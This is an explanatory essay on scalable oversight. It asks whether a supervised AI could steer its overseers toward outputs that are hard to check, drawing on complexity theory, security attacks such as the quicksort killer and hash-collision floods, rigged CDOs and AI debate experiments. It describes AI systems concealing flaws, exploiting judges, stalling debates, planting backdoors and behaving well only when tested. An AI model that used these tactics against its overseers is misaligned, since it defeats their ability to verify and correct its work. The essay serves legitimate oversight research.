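# Can a supervised AI system choose outputs that are hardest to check?

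## Why it matters who chooses what the overseer must check

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check by hand. Developers train these systems partly by rewarding outputs that somebody judged good, so a wrong judgment trains the wrong behaviour. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) describes the difficulty as supplying accurate training supervision when tasks are too complex for people to verify directly. The overseer is the person or weaker AI system that must accept, reject or reward the work, and it needs checks that take far less effort than doing the work again.

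*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who trains a language model to decide which laws a company has violated, based on hundreds of pages of the company's records. The model outputs a yes or a no for each law. A human expert could confirm the answers by reading all the records, but that much reading is expensive for one training label, so the developer wants a cheaper method.

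A check that takes little effort can succeed on nearly every instance (one particular question, claim or piece of work) and still fail on a few. How much those failures matter depends on how often the overseer encounters such instances. The supervised system has some influence over this because it writes the answers that the overseer must check, even when the developer sets the questions. If its answers come to fall among the instances where the check fails, the check may protect against very little, despite an excellent record.

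### Why overseers expect checking to be cheap

In everyday experience, checking an answer is often easier than finding one, which helps the overseer. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, uses sudoku as an example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, because solving a puzzle means trying many candidates, while checking a finished grid is trivial. He also argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, which gives developers a strong reason to look for checks that take little effort.

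Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made a similar case in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes upwards of 1,000 hours by his estimate. Four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet review committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. (NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so two committees would agree fairly often by chance, and the figure is less impressive than it looks.)

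Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, formalizes the same intuition. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP is the larger class. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares P to tasks that a person can demonstrate and NP to tasks that a person can only judge, such as a robot's backflip.

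But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ doesn't imply that work in general is easier to check than to do. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Wei gives simpler counterexamples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

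Leike also qualified his optimism, saying that inputs constructed by an adversary may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. He pointed to superhuman Go programs that still lose to simple exploits. The evidence from sudoku and conference reviewing doesn't bear on that caveat, since nobody designs a sudoku grid to defeat the person checking it.

### Typical cases and worst cases

"The effort of checking" can mean the effort needed to check an instance from the usual mix (the typical case) or the hardest instance that anyone could present (the worst case). The gap between the two can be very large, but it does no harm as long as hard instances stay rare.

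Suppose, for illustration, that 1 question in 10,000 is too hard for the overseer to check. If a source sends 1,000 questions without regard to how hard they are to check, on average 0.1 of them will be too hard, and there is about a 90% chance that none will be. If the source instead picks questions because they are hard to check, all 1,000 can be too hard, even though the overseer's ability and the pool of possible questions haven't changed. Even if the source picks only 1% of the questions this way and leaves the rest to chance, the overseer gets about ten that are too hard, a hundred times the average when all are left to chance.

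However, a source that can only draw questions at random and keep the hard ones will need about 10,000 draws for each hard question, or ten million for the full thousand, and it must be able to recognise which ones are hard. If a source can construct hard questions directly, they may take little more work than ordinary ones.

Computer security researchers have dealt with this difference for decades. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan’s Computer*, contrast ordinary programs, which have to withstand accidents, with cryptographic protocols, which have to withstand an opponent who can alter messages at will. These protocols may have only two to five messages, yet researchers still found flaws in well-known ones years after they were published. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, also distinguishes random faults from an adversary who tries to make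 things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

Anderson and Needham describe a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, without tying it to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money. A random fault would almost never change one valid account number into another and leave the PIN intact, so normal use would not have exposed the weakness.

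### Decomposition and debate

Decomposition can reduce the work of checking a claim by breaking it into subclaims that together determine whether it is true. An overseer who cannot judge the whole claim may be able to judge each part. Someone still has to choose which parts the overseer checks, and in AI debate a second AI system makes that choice.

In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge, who is the overseer here, decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical matter that may differ between settings.

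Their example of counting primes shows how little a judge might need to do. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many primes lie below 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong but her two counts add up to it, at least one of the counts is also wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half again. After 20 splits a single number is left, so the judge only has to check some addition and test one number for primality instead of a million. More generally, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can decide in theory, the number of transcript bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

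All of this depends on Bob knowing which part of an argument to point to. An obfuscated argument is a large argument known to contain a flaw that neither side can find with feasible effort, so Bob can't point to the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats such arguments as a major obstacle for debate.

In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues also tested how the choice of evidence affected a judge, a neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. Two programs, one honest and one lying, then took turns revealing real pixels. The honest program won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when it did not. Letting opponents choose the pixels therefore worked better than choosing them at random, and much of the gain came from making the liar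 commit to a digit.

When the judge was shown random pixels, its errors were spread more or less randomly across the digits, but the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. The liar could consult the judge while searching for moves, and so found where the judge was weak. This was a toy judge, and the clustering is probably partly due to a rule that only nonzero pixels could be shown, which stopped the honest side from showing a blank where an 8 would have ink. Even so, it is a clear example of how choosing what the judge sees can concentrate errors that would otherwise be scattered.

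Theorists judge such procedures by two properties, which Guan and colleagues define for a prover (the party making a claim) and a verifier (the party checking it). Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a correct output. Soundness means that no cheating prover can convince the verifier of an incorrect one, except with small probability. Soundness is a worst-case requirement because it covers every strategy a cheating prover might use. When an output would take too much work to check, the overseer must either give up soundness by accepting work that may be incorrect or give up completeness by rejecting work that may be honest and correct.

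### What steering requires

Steering means choosing or shaping outputs so that the overseer gets instances that are unusually hard to check. It can succeed only if such instances exist, the system can find or build them easily, and the overseer neither recognises nor penalises them.

Some tasks have no instances that are much harder to check than the rest. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is tedious, but about equally tedious whichever numbers are picked, so a system would gain little by choosing them. Where hard instances do exist, a system may have no practical way to find them. The ten million draws in the invented example might take more work than answering the questions honestly.

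Recognizing when an output is hard to check is probably where an overseer has the most control. An overseer with a time limit knows when a check has run over and can withhold the reward. This doesn't work if a hard instance looks like an ordinary one that has passed the check. Leike describes a hypothetical malicious AI system that writes code for training another model and secretly manipulates the source of randomness, which is enough to plant a backdoor. An evaluator who does not know this is possible would read the code, find nothing wrong and approve it. If some honest work is unavoidably hard to check, an overseer who penalizes difficulty will also penalize that work.

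The phrase "hard to check" also tends to cover problems that need different remedies. Some outputs take a lot of work for anyone to check. For example, it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very difficult for a person without the key to show that the resulting data is an encrypted picture of a dog, and hiring a better expert will not help.

Other outputs are hard to check only for this particular overseer. Shoppers cannot tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label lists, but a laboratory can. In such cases the overseer needs equipment, training or an assistant. How far such help can go is partly an open question. Chen, Kalai and Xi, in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), model an overseer who has a description of the computation but is too weak to carry it out. They leave the case of an overseer without that description to future work.

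An overseer can also misjudge outputs that are easy to check if they are persuasive enough. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the human tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. Even true statements can mislead an overseer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it. A larger checking budget does not help an overseer who sees no need to use it. Judge hacking means winning approval by exploiting a judge's weaknesses instead of being right. It can occur together with steering, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

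### Steering with and without a plan

The word "choose" suggests intent, and a system might engage in deliberate steering by working out that a certain kind of answer will exhaust its overseer and giving that kind for that reason. But training can also produce the same pattern in a system that has no such plan.

Suppose that 30% of a system's answers contain a flaw, whether they are brief or long. The overseer catches 90% of the flaws in brief answers and 20% of those in long ones, and rewards every answer in which it finds no flaw. Brief answers then earn the reward 73% of the time and long answers 94% of the time. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so the system shifts towards long answers. This can happen even if nobody wants flaws to be harder to find and the system has no representation of the overseer. A commenter on the forum post *A minimal viable product for alignment* made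 the general point as an objection to plans to hand safety research to AI systems, arguing that selecting for research that looks promising to a human reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer.

The difference affects what developers may be able to detect. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, separate mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it does so knowingly. They expect ordinary testing to work well against mistakes because no adversary is involved. But they use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training, so selected steering can count as misalignment. It should still be easier to catch than deliberate steering. A habit selected by training should show up as longer checking times or more missed errors when developers compare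 early and late versions of a model on questions with known answers. But a system that steers deliberately could behave well whenever it recognised such a comparison.

### Four questions for each case

We can compare cases as different as a theorem, a debate between people and a training run by asking who chooses the instance to be checked, what is needed to make it, whether its maker knows where the flaw is, and what restores reliable checking. In the bank fraud, the criminal chose the card, needed access to a card-encoding machine to make it, and knew exactly what was wrong with it. The bank restored reliable checking by moving its own machines fully online.

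The available remedies depend on whether the system that produced a flawed argument also identified the flaw. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's internal computations, which they think would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though perhaps not to refute. That helps only if those computations contain the location of the flaw. If a system produced the argument without identifying where it goes wrong, reading its computations would not reveal the flaw.

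## How cheaply hard instances can be found: results from complexity theory

Drawing questions at random is a slow way to find hard ones because it ignores what the system may know about how the overseer works. For several well-defined tasks, computer scientists have worked out how much faster someone can find hard instances by using that knowledge.

### Inputs built against a known procedure

Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one item from a list, the pivot, and compares every other item with it to split the list into smaller and larger items. It then sorts each part the same way. When the pivots fall near the middle, the parts roughly halve each time, and sorting n items takes about n log<sub>2</sub> n comparisons. When each pivot is almost the smallest item left, each round removes only an item or two, and the number of comparisons grows with n<sup>2</sup>.

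McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, published a short program that forces quicksort into its slow case. The standard sorting routine in C compares items only by calling a function that the user supplies. In McIlroy's version of that function, the items start without values, and any item without a value counts as larger than every item with one. When quicksort compares two items without values, the function gives one of them a value higher than any it has already assigned. The pivot soon gets a value, so nearly all the remaining items count as larger than it. By the end, the assigned values form an ordinary list, and a routine that makes no random choices will be just as slow if it sorts that list again.

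McIlroy's trick made the quicksort routine in Digital Unix, an operating system of the time, remove only two items per round. Sorting an even number n of items therefore took (n − 1) + (n − 3) + … + 1 comparisons, or n<sup>2</sup>/4. For a million items that is 250 billion, whereas n log<sub>2</sub> n is about 20 million. A computer that makes 100 million comparisons a second would need 42 minutes instead of a fifth of a second. A single slow run produces a bad list, so McIlroy didn't have to search for one. But the trick is specific to quicksort. Insertion sort, a simpler method, made only n − 1 comparisons against it, the fewest possible.

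In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) used the same kind of gap to attack working software. Many programs keep data in a hash table, a set of numbered buckets, and use a formula (the hash function) to pick each item's bucket. When the items spread evenly, adding one takes a step or two. When they all land in the same bucket, the program has to look through everything in it before adding the next item. This practically never happens by accident. With 1,000 buckets, the chance that ten random items all share one is 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>.

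The hash function in the programming language Perl was public. It processed text one character at a time, updating a running value that started at zero. Crosby and Wallach used half an hour of computer time to search for eight-letter strings that returned this value to zero, and found 46. Any sequence of these strings also ends at zero, so by joining three at a time they got 46<sup>3</sup>, or 97,336, strings that all go in the same bucket. Joining four at a time would give over four million with no more searching. Perl took 6,506 seconds to load about 90,000 of the strings, while a later version with a different hash function took under two seconds.

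They also attacked Bro, a program that monitors network traffic for signs of intrusion, which makes it a kind of overseer. Its hash function was so simple that they could use algebra to find 65,536 packets that collided. When they sent these packets in a well-chosen order, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides, Bro dropped 71% of its incoming traffic. An intruder could have done something else unobserved while Bro was overloaded.

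These attacks exploit a procedure that works the same way every time. A person who received thousands of similar and unusually tedious cases would probably notice, and could change method or complain. But McIlroy's trick doesn't require knowing quicksort's code, only controlling the answers to its comparisons. An AI system that answers an overseer's questions about its own work has similar control if it hasn't committed to the details beforehand, because it can settle each detail after hearing the question. This fits the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, where the honest program won more often when the lying program had to name its digit in advance.

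### Randomness drawn after the adversary commits

The usual defence is to make some of the procedure's choices at random. If quicksort picks its pivots at random, about half of them fall in the middle half of the sorted order, whatever the list. Each of these pivots leaves no part larger than three quarters of the list, so about 48 of them are enough to reduce a million items to one. Because only about half of the pivots are this good, an item goes through on average at most about 100 rounds, compared with up to half a million in the Digital Unix case. This holds for every list, so an adversary gains nothing by choosing a bad one in advance.

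For hash tables, Crosby and Wallach recommend universal hashing. When the program starts, it picks one hash function at random from a large family in which any two different items have only a small chance of colliding. An attacker who doesn't know which function the program picked cannot prepare a set of colliding strings. In early trials with Perl, the change made programs at most about 10% slower, and sometimes made them faster.

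However, the random choice only helps if it comes after the adversary has committed to an input. McIlroy's comparison function defeats random pivots too, because it decides the order of the items during the sort, when the pivot is already in use. Notes in OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, a copy of his program, list 8,388,649 comparisons for 4,096 items with random pivots, although n log<sub>2</sub> n is only about 49,000. Randomness also fails if the adversary can predict it. Kazmenko pointed out in *Worst-case performance of quickSort / getPivot*, a discussion on a programmers' mailing list, that somebody can build a bad list against random pivots and reuse it if the program restarts its random number generator from the same seed.

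Another defence is to detect a hard case and switch methods. Introsort begins as quicksort, but after too many rounds of splitting it changes to a method with a guaranteed n log n running time. OpenBSD's notes list 151,580 comparisons for introsort on the same 4,096 items, about three times the typical number. Crosby and Wallach examined a server for internet addresses that stops searching a bucket after 100 entries and treats the record as missing. This does little harm, because the server can fetch the record again. Overseers of AI work often have no such fallback, because they lack a slow but certain method for the questions they most need help with.

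An overseer can still use randomness, for example by waiting until the system has submitted its work and then randomly choosing the reviewers or the parts of an argument to examine. This helps only if a fair share of the possible choices would reveal the problem. Random pivots work in quicksort because every list has plenty of good ones. If all the available reviewers would miss the same flaw, choosing among them at random doesn't help.

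### When finding a hard problem costs as much as solving it

Some sorting methods are fast on every list, so a programmer worried about bad inputs can use one of those. Many problems in NP have no known method that is fast on every input. Their worst cases are probably very hard to solve, but finding one could take a little work or a lot.

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, invents a sequel to the story in which the young Carl Friedrich Gauss's teacher told the class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. The teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge on his clever pupil and looks for problems that Gauss cannot solve. Grouse must be able to show the class an answer afterwards, so he can only set problems whose solutions are easy to check. Whether he can succeed depends on open questions about computation, so Impagliazzo describes five possible worlds. In one,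 called Algorithmica, P equals NP and Gauss can solve every problem Grouse sets.

In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day, and a year to find one that would take Gauss more than a month. Formally, NP problems are intractable in the worst case but tractable on average for every samplable distribution, meaning every distribution from which an efficient program can generate problems using random numbers.

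"Tractable on average" here means that the share of problems needing more than T steps must fall as T grows, at least as fast as some power of 1/T. Suppose, for example, that 1 problem in √T needs more than T steps. Grouse would then have to draw about a million problems to find one that needs more than a trillion steps, and he would also have to work out which one it was. He may have to work less than Gauss, but his advantage is limited (at most polynomial, in computer science terms).

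In such a world an overseer has some protection if she can put in about as much effort as the system she supervises. That condition is hard to meet, because a developer may use far more computation to train a model than anyone will ever use to check its answers. The effort of searching also matters less if the searcher can reuse what it finds, as Crosby and Wallach did with their 46 strings.

Impagliazzo gives two reasons why Heuristica might be less comfortable than it sounds, even without an opponent choosing hard problems. One is that new problems often arise from the solutions to earlier ones. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that the work on each problem counts as part of thinking up the next. The total time then triples with every problem. If the first took an hour to think up, the tenth would be finished after about 59,000 hours, or nearly seven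 years. A long research project in which each question depends on the last result could slow down in the same way.

His other example is the design of computer chips. A designer wants the smallest circuit that does a certain job, and would like a way to check that a circuit does it correctly. In Heuristica the checking method works on most circuits, but the smallest ones are rare and may be the ones on which it fails. Optimising hard for one property produces unusual instances, and a method's success on ordinary instances may be little evidence that it will work on these. The same could happen when training selects outputs for some property other than being hard to check.

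Nobody knows whether we live in Heuristica. Impagliazzo thought that the real world most resembled Cryptomania, where public-key cryptography is possible, because as far as anyone knew the RSA encryption system was secure. Modern cryptography depends on problems that are easy to generate and hard to solve, and such problems don't exist in Heuristica. But this concerns NP as a whole. For a particular kind of checking, such as reviewing a medical argument, hard cases could still take a lot of computation to find, and we can't tell from complexity theory whether they do.

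The remaining two worlds differ in whether Grouse knows the answer. In Pessiland he can easily produce problems that Gauss cannot solve, but he cannot solve them either, so he could not show the class a solution. In Minicrypt he can start from an answer and build a problem around it. This requires a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. For example, Grouse could choose two large prime numbers, multiply them, and ask Gauss for the factors, which Grouse would already know.

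### Using a solver to find its own errors

In Heuristica, Gauss can have a different method for each source of problems. Most overseers are in a weaker position because they choose a way of checking before they know what they will have to check. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) studied this situation in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy…*, using SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether a formula made of true-or-false variables and the words "and", "or" and "not" has a solution, meaning a setting of the variables that makes the whole formula true.

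Their theorem concerns algorithms that run in polynomial time, so that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. It has two parts:

- If P is not equal to NP, then for every deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that tries to decide SAT, there is a samplable distribution on which, for infinitely many input lengths, the algorithm errs with probability at least 1/6.
- If NP is not equal to RP, the same holds for every randomised polynomial-time algorithm, with an error probability above 3/100. (RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can decide without ever wrongly accepting an input.)

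Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* later raised the error probability for randomised algorithms to just under 1/3, under a closely related assumption.

The proof of the deterministic part uses the algorithm to find formulas that it gets wrong. Let the solver be any fast program that supposedly decides SAT. Gutfreund and colleagues build a second program, the searcher, which uses the solver to look for solutions. If the solver outputs "yes" for a formula, the searcher sets the first variable to false, then to true, and runs the solver on both resulting formulas. If the solver outputs "yes" for either one, the searcher keeps that setting and moves on to the next variable. Once it has set every variable, it checks whether the settings make the formula true.

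The solver's answers may also be inconsistent during the search. Consider the formula "(a or b) and not (a and b)", which reduces to "b" if a is false and to "not b" if a is true. A solver that outputs "yes" for the whole formula and "no" for both reduced ones must be wrong about at least one of the three, because any solution to the whole formula makes a either true or false. The searcher then stops and returns all three formulas. It never wrongly accepts a formula, because it accepts one only after finding and checking a solution.

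Next, Gutfreund and colleagues write down the statement "there is a formula of length n that has a solution, but for which the searcher finds none". Given such a formula and its solution, anybody can quickly verify the statement by checking the solution and running the searcher. This puts the statement in NP, and a standard translation turns it into a SAT formula, F. If P is not equal to NP, no fast searcher can succeed on every formula, so F has a solution for infinitely many values of n. For each of those values, running the searcher on F has three possible outcomes:

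- The solver contradicts itself, which gives up to three formulas with an error among them.
- The solver outputs "no" for F. But F has a solution, so F itself is an instance that the solver gets wrong.
- The searcher finds a solution to F. That solution spells out a formula on which the searcher fails, and running the searcher on this formula exposes either a wrong "no" or a contradiction.

The finder (the whole procedure) ends with at most three formulas, and the solver is wrong about at least one. To prove the theorem, Gutfreund and colleagues generate the formulas for two related input lengths, which gives at most six of the right length. They then choose one of these at random, which gives the 1/6 in the theorem.

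This is consistent with Heuristica, where the source of problems is fixed first and somebody can then find a method that does well on it. In the theorem, the method is fixed first, and the source can run it and generate problems based on what it does. The theorem does rule out what Gutfreund and colleagues call Super-Heuristica, a world in which a single method does well on every samplable source although no method does well on every input.

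The second part of the theorem shows that random choices by the solver don't prevent this. In quicksort, every list is easy for most choices of pivots, but a SAT formula can be hard for a large share of a solver's random choices. The proof shows how to find such formulas.

The theorem matters for oversight because searching for a flaw is often a problem in NP. The claim that some input makes a program misbehave is easy to verify with the input and can be very hard to verify without it. An overseer who accepts a program because her search missed such an input makes the same kind of error as a solver that wrongly outputs "no". If P is not equal to NP and her search were a fixed polynomial-time algorithm, someone with a copy of it could efficiently generate programs that, for infinitely many sizes, include at least one with a bug her search misses.

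That conclusion has several limits. The instances are hard only for the solver that the finder used, and a different solver might get all of them right. Gutfreund and colleagues do construct a single source of instances on which every polynomial-time algorithm makes errors, but generating those instances takes somewhat more than polynomial time, and the guaranteed error rate shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. The finder also counts as efficient even though it can do far more work than the solver. If the solver takes n<sup>a</sup> steps, the finder may take about n<sup>ca²</sup>, where c is a constant.

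The finder also does not supply a known answer. It produces a few formulas without identifying which one the solver gets wrong, and for some input lengths the solver may get them all right. Gutfreund and colleagues discuss a stronger tool that a colleague suggested, a "dream-breaker", which would output a formula together with a solution that the solver had missed. Such tools exist if one-way functions do, because one can choose the solution first, as Grouse does in Minicrypt. When the paper appeared, it was an open problem whether they also follow from the worst-case hardness of NP alone. A system that used only the theorem's method might therefore be unable to locate the flaw in its own output.

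The theorem doesn't cover human judges, because nobody has a complete description of how a person decides, so nobody can translate "there is an argument that this person would misjudge" into a formula. The proof also requires a definite "yes" or "no" every time, and a person can decline to answer. Even for computers, a result about infinitely many input lengths doesn't guarantee an error at any particular length. A neural network that stands in for a human judge comes closer to the theorem's conditions, since anyone with a copy can run it as often as they like. But ordinary trial and error would probably find its mistakes more easily than the method in the proof.

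### A flaw that the seller knows and the buyer cannot find

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a maker of hard instances who knows where the flaw is. It studies derivatives such as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle claims on many loans. The seller usually knows more than the buyer about which loans are bad. Economists call the bad ones lemons. The paper shows that derivatives can increase the harm from the seller's extra knowledge. In the traditional view, bundling reduces that harm, because a buyer who holds a broad mixture depends less on the quality of any one loan.

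In one of their examples, as Boing Boing (2009) describes it, a seller builds 1,000 CDOs from 1,000 classes of home mortgages. To illustrate the fraud with some invented numbers, suppose that each CDO contains 100 of the classes, that 20 classes are lemons, and that a CDO fails to pay out if it contains eight or more lemons. If the seller mixes the classes at random, a CDO contains two lemons on average, and only about 1 CDO in 3,000 fails. A dishonest seller instead puts ten lemons in each of 20 CDOs. All 20 then fail, although a buyer who assumed random mixing would have expected fewer than one failure among the 1,000.

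The buyer can see which classes each CDO contains but doesn't know which classes are lemons, and simple counts don't help much. Each lemon now appears in about 108 CDOs instead of 100, but under random mixing such counts typically vary by nearly 10 in either direction. Two rigged CDOs share about 13 classes instead of the usual 10, but many honest pairs share that many too.

One can draw the contents as a graph, with a dot for every CDO, a dot for every class, and a line wherever a CDO contains a class. Normally a tenth of the possible lines are present, but between the 20 rigged CDOs and the 20 lemons, half are. Computer scientists call this part of the graph a planted dense subgraph, because its lines are denser than those around it and somebody placed it in an otherwise random graph. The seller can plant one with almost no effort, but the buyer has to find it without knowing which dots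 to look at, and there are more than 10<sup>41</sup> ways to choose 20 classes out of 1,000.

A search with many possibilities isn't necessarily hard, since a clever method may avoid trying them all. Arora and colleagues therefore rely on an unproven assumption that, for suitable sizes, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell a graph with a planted dense subgraph from a random one. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* points out that this is not an assumption about worst-case complexity. It has to be stronger, because the seller needs the graphs she actually makes to be hard, not just a few exotic ones. The assumption also concerns large graphs, so a determined buyer with a good computer might well succeed on an example with only 1,000 CDOs.

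If the assumption holds, the result applies to human judgment more directly than the others do. The seller doesn't need a copy of the buyer's method, whether the buyer is a person, a bank or a computer, as long as the buyer uses a feasible amount of computation and looks only at the contents of the CDOs. Real buyers can also investigate the mortgages themselves, or refuse to buy anything so complicated. Refusing would protect them from the fraud but sacrifice completeness, since it would also shut out honest sellers.

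The seller's knowledge can also help the buyer. Her records may contain the list of lemons, so an auditor who could read them would not have to solve the graph problem. A court could also punish her, because she cannot claim that the pattern was an accident. Neither would be possible with a flaw that its maker couldn't locate. Randomness can help too, because if the seller had to list the classes before somebody else assigned them to CDOs by lot, she could still include lemons but could no longer concentrate them. This would be harder with an AI system that writes a large program, because arranging the parts is most of the work, and an overseer cannot shuffle them without breaking the program.

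## Human debates about physics problems and the obfuscated argument

Unlike the buyer of a rigged CDO, who has to look for the flaw alone, the judge in an AI debate has help, because each debater can win by pointing out flaws in the other's argument. Starting in 2019, a team at OpenAI tested how much this helps by having people stand in for the AI systems and debate physics problems. They concluded that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater could find.

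### What debate was supposed to achieve

In 2018 Irving and colleagues worked out how much debate could help a judge in theory. A judge that is a program running in polynomial time can settle only problems in P on its own, and with one debater it can also settle those in NP. With two debaters, Alice and Bob, it can settle whether Alice can make a statement to which Bob has no good reply. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

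In Go with a limited number of moves, for example, whether the first player can force a win depends on a tree of possible games that is far too large to examine. But two perfect players can settle this with a single game, and a novice can count the score at the end. That game is evidence about the whole tree because each player could have chosen a better move at any point if there were one. Irving and colleagues hoped that debates about ordinary questions would work in the same way. If Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, Alice might object that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob might answer that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge follows only this dispute and doesn't hear other arguments, such as which place has better beaches.

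The theorem assumes that the judge makes no errors and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy. Their example of counting primes shows why the second assumption matters. Bob has to know which half of the range Alice miscounted. He can count the primes below a million himself, but for primes below 2<sup>200</sup>, the best method they cite needs roughly 2<sup>100</sup> steps, or about 40,000 years on a computer that does 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second. Alice could invent a total and counts for the two halves that add up to it, and Bob couldn't tell which count was wrong.

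This failure does little harm, because nobody knows the true count and an honest debater would admit as much. The important cases are those where the debaters do know the answer. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 post, Barnes and Christiano write that they had hoped debate could handle cases where an AI system might know something in a compact form, but an explanation people could follow would be exponentially long. The debaters would unpack only the disputed parts for the judge. They had even extended the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class thought to be larger, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. That result also required debaters with unlimited computing power.

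### People in place of AI systems

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues date the early work to the second half of 2019. Its aim was to find ways to get correct and helpful answers from experts when the evaluators are not experts. The debaters knew physics well and had thought about the problems in advance. The judges were workers recruited online who knew little physics.

The first judges did badly, partly because they weren't paying attention or reasoned poorly, so the team added a screening test. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition kept out people who might have solved the debate problems without help.

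One problem was to predict what happens to the water level when floating icebergs with different things inside them melt. An iceberg of pure ice leaves the level unchanged, because it was already displacing its own weight in water. An iceberg with a lump of iron inside lowers the level, because the iron displaces its weight in water while the ice keeps it afloat, but only its volume once it sinks. Such questions are suitable for testing whether a judge can learn the answer from a debate, because many people find them confusing.

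Barnes said on the podcast AXRP in April 2021 that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The team tried a set of rules, looked for ways a dishonest debater could exploit them, and changed them. In free-form debates, for example, a dishonest debater could evade a criticism or insist that the real mistake was in the other side's argument. A judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of errors doesn't know which accusation to follow up.

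Under the revised rules, both debaters in each round answer a question and support their answers by answering subquestions. They can object to each other's claims, and one disputed claim becomes the question for the next round. The judge decides the debate based on the final round, when the question should be small enough to understand. Each round also includes the question of which answer the claims support, so a debater can challenge a misleading implication even if every claim is correct.

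A debater who wants to choose the next dispute has to give up a small part of her score. If she knows where the flaw is, she can do this several times, because she will eventually expose a clear error and win back more than she gave up. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument loses points and finds no error. If neither debater is willing to give up points, the debate ends, and if both are, one is picked at random to choose. Without this rule, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and keep the debate from ever ending.

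Barnes and Christiano added another rule, cross-examination, to deal with ambiguous language. In the iceberg debates, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air bubble inside it in one part of an argument, and only the ice in another. A judge who saw either part alone would notice nothing wrong. Under cross-examination, the system saves a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose a meaning to suit that dispute. Nobody can copy a person, so for human debates the team suggested bringing in a teammate who has read the debate only up to the statement in question, or letting debaters go back and change earlier moves after a surprising answer.

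Debaters also needed a way to say how sure they were. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while her opponent says 99.99%, the opponent will look better 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that gives debaters their best average score when they state their real belief. With a logarithmic score, for example, the opponent scores 0.02 points more than she does when the claim is true and 5.3 points less when it is false, so exaggerating lowers his average score by about 0.09 points.

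### Stalling with true statements

Even a debater who says nothing false or ambiguous can mislead a judge by wasting time. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, had already analysed this in a simplified model. Their debaters can only reveal true facts, and the judge draws the right conclusion from each fact but can consider only a fixed number of them.

Suppose an unlikely problem would make the correct answer wrong, unless an equally unlikely fix were also present. At first, neither possibility affects the judge's belief. If both are present, the dishonest debater can reveal the problem, and the judge's confidence in the correct answer falls sharply. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal the fix. This returns the judge to her original belief, but leaves less time for the evidence that matters. If the fix consists of four separate facts,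 one distraction takes four of the honest debater's turns, and three distractions take twelve.

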